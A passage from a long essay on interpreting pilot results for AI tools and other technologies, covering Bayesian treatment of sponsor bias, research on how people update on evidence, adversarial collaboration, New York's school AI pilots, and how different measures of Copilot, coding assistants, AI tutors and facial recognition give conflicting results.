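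Suspicion that a city rigs its pilots does not weaken a reported failure, because a rigged pilot never reports one. Take a believer who gives the tutor a 90% chance of working. Of 1,000 such tutors, 900 work, and honest pilots would fail 180 of them by bad luck. Honest pilots would also fail 95 of the 100 useless ones. After a reported failure, the believer should therefore drop to 180 out of 275, or 65%. Allowing for rigged pilots removes the same share of failures from both groups, so the figure stays at 65%.

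| Suspected chance that the city would report success regardless | Sceptic at 10%, after a reported success | Believer at 90%, after a reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 65% |
| 5% | 48% | 65% |
| 10% | 39% | 65% |
| 30% | 22% | 65% |
| 100% | 10% | No failure could appear |

The credibility of good news therefore depends on whether the pilot could have reported failure. The pilot in the last row could not have, so the sceptic learns nothing from its result. Even a 5% suspicion lowers the result's credibility by 16 points.

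A larger trial hardly helps. Even if it were so large that an honest evaluator could never get the answer wrong, a sceptic with the 30% suspicion would still be only 27% confident that the tutor works, because almost all the remaining doubt is about the city. Choosing the schools by lot doesn't help either, because it addresses a different worry, that the 30 schools with the tutor were better to begin with. The city would do better to spend the money on reducing the sceptic's suspicion, for example by using an evaluator it cannot overrule.

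The model also explains some behaviour that looks like stubbornness. Before the result, the sceptic put the chance that the city had fixed the outcome at 30%. Once the city reports success, that should rise to 77%, because the sceptic thinks the tutor probably doesn't work, so an honest pilot was unlikely to succeed. A believer in the tutor who started with the same suspicion should raise it only to 37%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same press release and reach very different conclusions about the city's honesty.

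Real sponsors rarely invent results. They are more likely to leave out the margins of error, as the Department of Health did in its telehealth leaflet. Readers had good reason to be suspicious of that leaflet, but they could later trust the evaluators, who reported costs that their funder can hardly have wanted. Vaganay's largely reassuring findings also suggest that 30% would be harsh for British departments of that period, but even an inaccurate suspicion can have this effect.

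### What people do with unwelcome evidence

Sceptics in these calculations always move in the direction of the evidence, if only a little. Psychologists have long suspected that real people sometimes move the other way. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the classic experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. The students rated each study and reported how their views had changed, on scales from −8 to 8.

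Students who favoured the death penalty gave the study that supported their view an average of 1.5 for how well it was conducted, and gave the other −1.6. Opponents gave the study that supported their view −0.3 and the other −2.1. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against. Many scholars came to expect this sort of backlash whenever people with strong opinions read evidence on the subject. A city that believed them might conclude that running pilots for sceptics was pointless.

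The students' low marks for unwelcome studies don't by themselves show bad reasoning, because anyone who thinks a conclusion unlikely has some reason to suspect the study behind it, as the sceptic in the model does. It is more alarming that the two sides moved further apart, but the evidence for that has weakened. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, point out that every student in 1979 read the same mixed evidence. Without a comparison group, Lord and colleagues could not show what effect the evidence had. The students also estimated how much their own opinions had changed, and later researchers who measured opinions before and after did not find the polarisation.

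Guess and Coppock therefore ran three experiments that randomly assigned what people saw. In June 2016, days after the mass shooting in Orlando, they showed 2,122 Americans a graph suggesting that gun laws reduce gun deaths, a graph suggesting the opposite, or no graph. In another experiment, 1,169 people watched videos for and against a higher minimum wage. For the last, they updated the 1979 materials and gave 686 people different mixtures of studies on the death penalty. They estimated the effects separately for people who started on each side. Of 24 estimates, 23 pointed in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant.

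The death penalty experiment also repeated the 1979 design exactly, with 118 people, and Guess and Coppock report in their online appendix that the results were almost the same as the original's. People marked down the study they disliked and said their views had become more extreme. Yet in the randomised comparisons, people who had received more evidence for one side ended up closer to that side. A union official who calls the city's pilot shoddy may still have become a little less sure that the tutor is useless.

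The evidence changed people's factual beliefs more than their policy views. Replacing two studies against the death penalty with two in its favour shifted belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, whichever side people had started on. Support for the death penalty moved by about 0.7 of a point among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. Guess and Coppock caution that an average can hide a few people whose original views hardened, that participants in two of the three experiments were online workers, and that reading a summary alone is very different from arguing about it in a hostile public meeting. A city should probably count it as progress if the union accepts that scores rose, even if it still opposes the purchase.

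### How officials read results

In November 2014, researchers invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take a survey, and 954 did. The survey asked for their views on private companies running public services, and later showed them invented figures on how satisfied parents were with two schools. The councillors had to work out from raw numbers that 84 per cent of parents were satisfied with one school and 75 per cent with the other. Some saw the schools labelled A and B, and others saw them labelled public and private. Another group of councillors answered the same kind of question about road maintenance.

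With neutral labels, about three-quarters of councillors picked the better-performing supplier, whatever their politics. With other labels, between 84 and 98 per cent of the councillors whose views the figures supported most strongly answered correctly, compared with between 38 and 61 per cent of those whose views the figures contradicted most strongly. Distrust of the source can't easily explain these mistakes, because councillors only had to say which of two suppliers had done better in the table on the screen.

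More evidence did not fix the problem. In a further experiment, on rehabilitation after injuries, councillors saw one, three or five comparisons that all favoured the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between the two political extremes grew from 28 to 50 percentage points with more comparisons. Most of that growth came from councillors who liked the answer finding it more often. The gap also grew when the public provider did better, but that result was statistically uncertain, and extra information did not widen the gap in a sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes. The invented city might reasonably infer that a 40-page dashboard would persuade the union less than one figure with the division already done.

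The Danish questions had a single right answer. Interpreting an uncertain estimate is harder, and Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how officials do this. Their main sample came from evaluation workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, where 162 of 526 eligible people took part. Government officials, aid agency staff and researchers drew their priors by spreading probability over the possible effects of a development programme. They then saw results with randomly varied estimates and intervals, and drew their beliefs again. Vivalt and Coville could compare each person's new beliefs with those Bayes' theorem would have given from that person's prior.

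The participants learned from the results, but they changed their estimates more in response to good news than to equally bad news, and they paid too little attention to the width of the intervals. Together, these habits could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than a strict Bayesian with the same prior would. The participants' 95 per cent ranges were 31 per cent too narrow. Researchers were no less biased than officials, although officials started out more optimistic and more certain about programmes they knew less about.

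These people had chosen to spend a week learning about evaluation, and most presumably wanted development programmes to succeed. A teachers' union might lean the other way and react more strongly to a disappointing result. But ignoring the interval is a problem for any audience, because the scepticism limit depends heavily on the interval's width. A reader who overlooks the interval will find a gain from 60 schools no more persuasive than the same gain from a much smaller pilot. Vivalt and Coville found that people took more account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of intervals. The city could easily try this by putting "30 schools with the tutor, 30 without" next to the 0.15, and could have the evaluator calculate the limit of 0.09 for readers who won't do it themselves.

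### From belief to adoption

Some officials do act on what they learn. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities on two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities in total. In one, mayors and other local leaders were willing to pay to learn the findings of studies on early childhood programmes, and they revised their beliefs after hearing them. They valued large studies more than small ones, which is a little more encouraging than the workshop participants' neglect of intervals. In the other experiment, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and gave them template letters. This raised the share of municipalities that sent reminders by 10 percentage points.

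Tax reminder letters are an easy case because they are cheap, they bring in money, and hardly anybody campaigns against them. Yet most of the mayors who would not otherwise have sent them still didn't.

Cities can also neglect evidence that they produced themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested version in 27 per cent of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which. The most important factor was whether the city already sent the message being tested. Cities kept about two-thirds of the changes to existing messages, but only about one in eight of the new messages.

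DellaVigna, Kim and Linos attribute this mainly to inertia, which could work against sceptics as easily as for them. By the end of the invented pilot, 30 schools would have the tutor installed and on the timetable. Even if the results were poor, it would stay there unless someone decided to remove it.

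## Letting opponents choose the outcomes

Deciding whether to remove the tutor would be easier if the people arguing about it had agreed beforehand which results matter. The invented city chose a maths test and learned only after the result that the teachers' union and the parents' group had wanted to know other things.

Before drawing lots, the city could have found out who objected and asked each of them what result would change their mind. It could then have turned the answers into outcomes to measure, had both sides write down what they expected, and agreed with the critics on what each result would mean. This would have cost little compared with a year of software in 30 schools, though the city would have had to give its critics some control over what counted as success.

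### Finding out who objects, and to what

In New York, even the teachers' union's view of AI in schools is hard to establish. The United Federation of Teachers (UFT) welcomed the new limits on screens in September 2026 but complained that the AI policy left many questions unanswered. A week later it was due to host a news conference with Microsoft about AI in schools, according to ABC7 New York's *Teachers unions, Microsoft to make 'major announcement' on AI in NYC schools* (2026). A caucus within the union belongs to the AI Moratorium (AIM) Coalition, which campaigns for a two-year halt. The coalition's *AI Moratorium Coalition Rejects DOE Inadequate AI Guidance* (2026) also lists a climate group and a student-privacy group as members, and no single result is likely to satisfy both.

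Some objectors have already said what they want. In a post for Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, Clancy, who leads a parents' group in the coalition, asked that schools not use AI without protections for children's cognitive development and mental health, and against the "de-skilling" of teachers. A sponsor could ask what signs of these harms a parent or teacher would expect to see in a classroom using an AI tutor, and how soon.

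Some objections can't be settled by a pilot. At an April 2026 meeting of the Panel for Educational Policy, which votes on the school system's contracts, LaTicia Thompson rejected AI until every child had a good schoolyard to play in, according to NYC Public School Parents' *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026). Her objection concerns what else the money could buy, so the city would have to address it through its budget.

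### From answers to outcomes

Medicine has a well-developed way of doing this. Trials of the same disease often measured different outcomes, so doctors could not compare them, and researchers did not always choose outcomes that mattered to patients. Many fields have responded with a core outcome set, an agreed minimum list of outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure and report.

*The COMET Handbook* (Williamson et al., 2017) describes how to make a core outcome set. Researchers collect candidate outcomes from past trials and from interviews with patients. Patients and clinicians then score each outcome from 1 to 9 for importance, see how the others scored it, and score it again. A common rule keeps an outcome if at least 70 per cent of people score it 7 or higher and fewer than 15 per cent score it 3 or lower. Some projects apply the rule to patients and clinicians separately,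 so that neither group can outvote the other. They discuss how to measure the outcomes only after the list is settled.

Patients do change the list of outcomes. In the early 1990s, rheumatologists agreed a core set for rheumatoid arthritis that included swollen joints, pain and disability. When their international group, OMERACT, invited patients to its 2002 conference, the patients brought up fatigue, which was not in the set. John Kirwan and colleagues (2007) reported that the group now recommended measuring it in trials of the disease. But investigators do not always use core sets. Karen Hughes and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of how often trials used them and found that the share ranged from none in some fields to about four-fifths in rheumatoid arthritis.

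In the invented city, the union asks about teachers' hours and whether pupils can do the maths without the tutor. The parents ask about privacy incidents and screen time. The city keeps its own maths test. It would be wise to stop at about five outcomes, because the more the city tests, the more likely one is to look good or bad by luck, unless the analysis corrects for the number of outcomes. The table shows what the parties might write down before the draw, using invented figures.

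| Outcome, and who asked for it | The city expects | The critics expect | What they agree in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths test (city) | Gain of 0.20 | No gain | If the whole interval is above zero, the union accepts that scores rose |
| Maths without the tutor (union) | Gain of 0.15 | No gain, or a loss | Without a clear gain here, the city stops saying that pupils learned more |
| Teachers' weekly hours (union) | Two fewer | One more | If hours rise, the city stops saying that the tutor saves time |
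| Pupils' weekly time on screens (parents) | 40 minutes more | 90 minutes more | More than an hour extra counts as a cost, whatever the scores |
| Privacy incidents (parents) | None | At least one | A confirmed incident counts against the tutor; a clean year proves little |

Everybody expects screen time to rise, so the pilot will show only how much it rises. The parties have to negotiate how much extra screen time a gain in maths is worth, and they can do that more calmly before they know which side the results support.

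### Writing down forecasts

Psychologists worked out rules for this sort of bargain during a dispute. Daniel Kahneman had shown that people who read about a politically committed young woman often rate her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig held that the mistake disappears if researchers ask how many of a hundred such women fit each description. The two tested this together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published the result with a set of rules for what they called adversarial collaboration (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, 2001).

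Under the rules, the opponents design the first study together and try to name results that would change their minds, at least to some extent. They also explain beforehand how they would interpret results they do not expect, and the arbiter records this so that nobody can misremember it. Both accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive. Each may then propose another, because people who dislike a result tend to think of new reasons to doubt it. The arbiter controls the data and, if one side walks out, can publish with the other, as long as the paper explains what happened. Everyone signs the same paper, and those who still disagree write separate discussions of a length agreed in advance.

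Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock argue in *Adversarial Collaboration: The Next Science Reform* (2023) that rival scholars who work apart tend to set up tests that favour their own side. They want each side to start by describing the dispute in terms the other would accept. The invented city could do this in an afternoon by writing out the union's case against the tutor and asking the union to correct it.

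Forecasts also make a result easier to interpret. Suppose that for the maths test the city is 95% sure that the true gain lies between 0.10 and 0.30, and the union is 95% sure that it lies between −0.10 and 0.10. Each forecast then has a standard error of about 0.05, the same as the pilot's. Adding the two squares and taking the square root gives 0.07, the typical gap between a well-judged forecast and the pilot's result. The result of 0.15 is 0.05 from the middle of the city's forecast, or 0.7 of a typical gap. It is 0.15 from the middle of the union's, or 2.1 typical gaps. On bell curves, the result was therefore more probable under the city's forecast by a factor of

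e^((2.1² − 0.7²) ÷ 2) ≈ 7

A bystander who had thought the two forecasts equally good should now favour the city's by seven to one. The two sides should change their views less. Each forecast is about as precise as the pilot, so by Bayes' theorem each side's new best guess is halfway between its forecast and the result, at 0.175 for the city and 0.075 for the union. This halves the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.10. If the city had forecast 0.10 and the union 0.05, the pilot could hardly have provided evidence for one forecast over the other, and the two sides would have done better to argue about a different outcome.

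### How these collaborations end

Some joint studies by opponents have ended in agreement. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had published conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. They designed four experiments together, with Edwin Locke as the neutral party (Latham, Erez and Locke, *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*, 1988). Much of the difference in their results arose because Latham had explained the reasons for the goals he assigned, while Erez had given curt instructions.

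Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth, again with Mellers, settled a dispute about whether happiness stops rising above a certain income (*Income and Emotional Well-Being*, 2023). In Killingsworth's data, happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people. Kahneman's earlier study had found a plateau because its questions measured misery but didn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones.

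Hertwig and Kahneman did not reach agreement. The mistake appeared in some versions of the question but not in others, and they interpreted the results differently. In a much larger project, supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed in advance on each theory's predictions, and neutral laboratories tested them on 256 people (Cogitate Consortium, *Adversarial Testing of Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness*, 2025). Some predictions of both theories failed, but the leading supporters did not give up their theories.

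Two of these four well-known cases ended in agreement, but four cases are far too few to estimate a rate. The true rate is probably lower, because collaborations that break down seldom get published. Kahneman recalled in a 2022 lecture that people who took part, himself included, rarely changed their minds. In both successes, the dispute turned out to rest on a detail of method that neither side had much reason to defend. The union's doubt about the extra attention that the 30 schools received is a similar question of method, but joint research is unlikely to remove its suspicion that the city wants larger classes.

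### New York's pilots and coalition

New York has the beginnings of such an arrangement. The city has promised a Technology in Schools Coalition of students, educators, parent leaders, elected officials, advocates, union partners and experts, which will assess both its five AI pilots and the moratorium. Up to 50,000 high-school students may use AI tools in class under the pilots, or about 17 per cent of high-school students according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). For example, Edia coaches students through maths problems for up to 20 minutes a week, and Quill gives them 15 minutes of practice in close reading.

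When the city published the policy in New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, it had chosen the tools but settled little else, and it was still forming the coalition. According to the NYC Mayor's Office, Robert Carroll and Julie Samuels had announced that they would serve. Carroll is a state legislator who had introduced a similar bill. Julie Samuels runs Tech:NYC, an industry group, and had already recommended giving high-school students more time with AI. The coalition is advisory, and its report is due in April 2027, before the school year ends, so it will have at most about seven months of evidence on what students learned.

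The outcomes are the weakest part. Mayor Mamdani promised that the pilots would have "defined learning goals", and the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, promised monitoring "from day one" (NYC Mayor's Office). The written policy mentions only a "limited evaluation plan" that the school system was still developing. It also describes the tools as engaging students in "productive struggle", a claim that many critics doubt and a pilot could test. The city's standard review of classroom software covers privacy and security, but not yet whether students learn from a product.

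State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Council Member Carmen De La Rosa asked the chancellor to postpone the pilots because they had "no prior evaluation criteria established", according to BKReader's *Mixed Reactions About NYC's New AI Ban in Schools*. The AIM Coalition also complained about the lack of metrics, Mills Rodrigo reports, although one member, third-grade teacher Kyle DeAngelis, was "overall very pleased" with the policy. A sponsor should welcome these objections, because the critics are asking for evidence.

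Other critics think the city's moratorium is too strict. Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who now heads the Robin Hood Foundation, argued that educators already use these tools to give students faster feedback. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, that poorer children would suffer because better-off families will give theirs access to AI anyway. The coalition could track outcomes based on both arguments, such as how long students wait for comments on their work and how far AI skills differ between richer and poorer students when they reach high school.

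The coalition will struggle to judge the moratorium without knowing how much AI schools used before it. City officials have admitted that they have little hard data on this, and they declined to release a survey of schools about it. They also took more than a month to hand over the list of 38 products whose AI features they had barred. Several of the companies on the list said they did not know why their features were barred, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). Withholding the survey makes it easier to suspect that the city would also withhold a bad pilot result.

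The coalition could still fix much of this. Before anyone sees the pilots' results, its members can choose outcomes and write down forecasts, and the city can publish both.

### Why critics might not cooperate, and what to do about it

Some objectors will refuse to take part. Clancy told Klein that the pilots would make high-school students "guinea pigs for big tech", and someone who believes that has good reason not to help design the experiment. A sponsor can still take outcomes from what such critics have published, send them the draft, and print their reply. This follows the rule that lets an arbiter continue with only one side. It is a poor substitute for their participation, though, because critics who never made a forecast can't be held to one.

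Sponsors also worry that critics will demand more after a good result. Some will, and a written forecast at least lets everyone see it happen. But a new objection may be valid. If teachers discover in March that pupils have learned to coax answers out of the tutor, the union should be free to object even though it did not foresee this in September. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman allowed for hindsight by letting each side propose a further study. Sponsors should be held to their written forecasts too. England's Department of Health changed its own standard after the telehealth trial, when it argued that the missing savings would come "at scale".

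Critics may also choose outcomes that are too rare for a pilot to detect reliably, such as privacy incidents. Suppose that in a typical year one school in 20 using the tutor had a serious leak, and that leaks struck schools independently. The chance that all 30 pilot schools would avoid a leak is 0.95^30, or about 21%. The city could therefore see no leaks in the pilot year, then about 25 a year once 500 schools used the tutor. Instead of counting leaks, the parents could ask an auditor to check what records the company holds, who can open them, and whether it deletes a child's data on request, which could reveal problems in the first month.

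Sometimes a pilot doesn't test the harm its opponents fear. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the AIM Coalition, fears that chatbots will harm teenagers' mental health. Mamdani says that none of New York's five tools is a chatbot, so Meijer would learn almost nothing about that danger even from a perfect result. The city should admit this before it publishes the pilot results.

The hardest objection to answer is that taking part lends legitimacy to something the critics reject. Leonie Haimson, who belonged to an earlier AI working group in New York, told the Panel for Educational Policy that the group was repeatedly promised a say in the city's AI guidance and then denied one. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 29 of the 51 council members signed a letter in June 2026 making a similar complaint on behalf of parents and teachers.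 By October, Haimson was advising parents on how to push back against the pilots (*Problematic ed tech products now approved for use for NYC schools*, 2026).

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein called it "placation" when officials let citizens advise but keep the right to decide. New York's coalition, as the city has described it, fits that definition. The Panel for Educational Policy has more power. At the April meeting it voted down a contract for an AI learning program for the youngest children, although three company representatives had come to defend it.

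In the invented city, the union could protect itself by insisting on a published statement that choosing outcomes does not mean supporting the tutor, and on space in the final report to disagree. It should also ask whether the decision on the tutor is still open. If the city has already signed a contract for every school, the union would probably do better to stay out.

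## How the choice of measure changes the result

Two groups can agree on an outcome and still get opposite results if they measure it differently. The invented city and its teachers' union might both accept "teachers' weekly hours" as an outcome, but the city might ask teachers in June how much time they thought the maths tutor had saved, while the union might have them log their hours every week. In several real deployments, evaluators measured the effects of one tool in two ways, and some of the results differed enough that the tool succeeded on one measure and failed on the other.

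### Time saved

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British government employees in twelve organisations tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Towards the end, the organisers asked them how much time it saved them each day, offering ranges from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The organisers took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). In a written statement to the UK Parliament (2025), the government called the method "robust".

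The survey had obvious weaknesses. Only 7,115 of 20,000 people answered, and if the rest had saved no time, the average saving would have been about 9 minutes. Those who answered had to guess how long their work would have taken without Copilot, which none of them had observed. The Government Digital Service advised readers to consult other research on what self-reported savings are worth.

One of the twelve organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, evaluated its own 1,000 licences more closely. It asked staff to keep a diary for a week, noting each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person had thrown away Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot. These corrections reduced the average saving, across all uses in the categories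 they corrected, from roughly an hour per use to a little under half an hour.

The diaries still relied on estimates, so the evaluators also planned to watch colleagues do the same tasks with and without Copilot. *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) described this plan while the work was under way. Eleven people took part, and an analyst who did not know which of them had used Copilot marked their work from 1 to 5. The table compares the two methods, using figures from the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

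| Task | Diary, as reported | Diary, corrected | Timed session | Accuracy with Copilot, and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 120 minutes saved | 36 minutes saved | 4 minutes slower | 1.5, 2.7 |
| Presentations | 48 minutes saved | No saving | 8 minutes faster | 1.5, 5 |
| Summarising research or reports | 96 minutes saved | 48 minutes saved | 29 minutes faster | 4, 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 12 minutes saved | 12 minutes saved | 13 seconds faster | 4.3, 4 |

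A supporter of Copilot could quote the first column, and a critic could quote the last column's figures for data analysis and presentations. The timed sessions had only two or three people in each group, so they prove little on their own, and one slow reader could account for most of the 29 minutes. The corrections are also debatable because they treat every extra task as wasted time, although a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up may be useful. But the sessions and the diaries disagreed on two of the four tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the department's conclusion that bias in the diaries had only a small effect.

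The department also found no robust evidence that the saved time led to more or better work, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any difference in those who had it. Some users said they spent the time on strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) had "no productivity improvement" in its headline. That goes further than the evidence, because the department had not made productivity a main aim and had collected little data on it. The Government Digital Service could present the same pilot as saving every user 13 days a year, while the trade press presented it as achieving nothing measurable.

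A third government evaluation shows that a better design cannot fully make up for a weak measure. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence, adjusting for differences such as grade and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, about a quarter less than the cross-government figure. This design was better than asking users alone, but all the figures were still self-reported, and the department warned that people tend to give favourable answers in surveys whatever they think.

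### Software developers against the clock

People can misjudge their own speed so badly that they get the direction wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The trial recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI.

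Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers one of 38 per cent.

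The programmers timed themselves, so the 19 per cent also rests on self-reports, though the researchers could check many of them against screen recordings. It is fairly easy to note that a task took two hours, but harder to estimate how long it would have taken without AI. The coin toss made that estimate unnecessary, because it provided similar tasks that the same people had done without AI. Some of the programmers also found working with AI less effortful, which may be easy to mistake for working faster.

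These results are weak evidence about today's tools. The programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, starting in August 2025, ten of the original programmers were about 18 per cent faster with AI (interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower). The 47 new recruits were about 4 per cent faster (interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower).

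METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, presumably the ones on which it would have helped most. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. In a progress report, METR (2026) said that recent models do speed programmers up materially. Timing tasks worked well as a measure in early 2025 but became unreliable within about a year because the programmers had come to depend on AI.

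Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate what an employer gains. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data display much faster than by hand, though the project hardly needed it. The respondents were volunteers, and only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so the figures may not represent the profession as a whole. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had learned from the earlier experiment to distrust their impressions.

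### Learning with the tutor on and off

For the parents in the invented city, the important question is whether children can do the maths without the tutor. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some pupils used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which followed teachers' instructions and gave hints instead of answers. Both tutors were based on OpenAI's GPT-4. A comparison group had only their notes and textbook.

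In each session, pupils worked on practice problems with whatever help their group was allowed, then sat an exam on the same material without help.

| Group | Practice problems, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better than the comparison group | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

A school that had recorded only the practice results would have judged both tutors a success. On the exam, GPT Base did harm and the other tutor made no difference. Many pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch", asking for solutions and copying them.

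Asking the pupils would not have revealed this. An early version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, noted that pupils who copied did not think they had learned any less. Pupils with AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Their teachers tended to dismiss the benefits of AI. A city that surveyed pupils and a union that surveyed teachers could therefore collect honest but contradictory answers, and neither set would be a good guide to exam results.

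A sponsor might object that the practice results are the ones that count, because these pupils will have AI for the rest of their lives. That is reasonable for some skills. Accountants, for example, are no longer tested on long division. But this is a claim about which outcome matters, and the city should state it openly before the pilot. The objection also depends on the AI being right or on pupils noticing when it isn't, and Bastani and colleagues worry that people who never learn the skill will be unable to check.

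The experiment took place in a single school, with a model that is now several generations old, and the exam came straight after the practice, so the invented city cannot use it to predict what its own tutor would do. Its results are still a reason for the city to check whether pupils could use the tutor during the test that produced the gain of 0.15 standard deviations. If they could, the 0.15 measures how well they did with the tutor's help, and the union's test without the tutor might have shown a gain or a loss.

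*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026), the Stanford review that Accelerate cited, found the same gap between practice and exam. In the 20 causal studies it reviewed, AI improved pupils' maths practice, programming projects and writing while they were using it, but the effects were mixed when pupils had to work alone. Many of these studies were short, and some were single 20-minute experiments.

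The Stanford SCALE initiative updated its review in November 2026 and now counts 52 causal studies, including the first five of pupils in American schools. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), pupils tended to learn more from AI that explained a topic or gave them practice than from AI that did their work, but neither use always helped. The invented city could no longer say that there was no American evidence, but the review would give it little help in predicting a particular tutor's effect over a year.

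Some classroom trials measure learning only during tutoring. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British schools on the online maths platform Eedi, in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model built for teaching, and approved most of its messages unedited. Pupils taught this way corrected their mistakes as well as pupils with human tutors alone. The researchers acknowledged that measuring longer-term learning would require a different approach.

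Three English trials should do better on this point. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in schools, began recruiting for them on 27 November 2026, and all three are due to run in spring and summer 2027.

In the first, 13- and 14-year-olds will use a guided version of Google's Gemini for maths homework for six weeks and take an assessment in class afterwards. In the second, 14- and 15-year-olds will revise science with a guided AI tool, the standard version of that tool or no AI, and sit an unaided test one or two weeks later. Researchers in the third will test how much biology pupils remember after about three weeks and how well they judge when to hand a task over to AI. The last measure addresses the overconfidence the Turkish pupils showed.

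The foundation's announcement describes only the science test as "unaided". An assessment in class is probably unaided too, but the whole result could depend on this, so a sceptic has good reason to ask for written confirmation.

### Two error rates for the same cameras

Time and learning are hard to measure, so some disagreement is likely. Errors are easier to count, but an error rate is a fraction, and a sponsor can make it look large or small by choosing what to divide by.

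Between 2016 and 2019 London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition, in which software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with those on a police watchlist. The force said that the system had an error rate of about 0.1 per cent. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the ten trials at the force's invitation. In their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), they counted 42 matches, of which officers confirmed eight as correct. Newspapers reported this as an error rate of 81 per cent.

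Both figures can be true. The force divided its errors by all the faces that the cameras had scanned, nearly all of which belonged to people nobody was looking for. The Essex figure divides them by the matches. Suppose, for illustration, that the cameras scanned 34,000 faces to produce those 42 matches, 34 of them without a confirmed identity:

errors per face scanned = 34 ÷ 34,000 = 0.1%

errors per match = 34 ÷ 42 = 81%

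The count of 34 is open to argument. Officers judged 16 of the matches not credible after viewing them on screen, and did not stop those people. They lost another four people in the crowd and never identified them. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person, which gives a third error rate of 64 per cent.

The force's error rate per face scanned showed that the cameras were very unlikely to pick out a given commuter by mistake. But an officer about to stop someone needs to know whether the match is right, and in these trials it usually wasn't. The force's figure was poor evidence on that question, because any system can achieve a low error rate per face if it scans enough innocent people.

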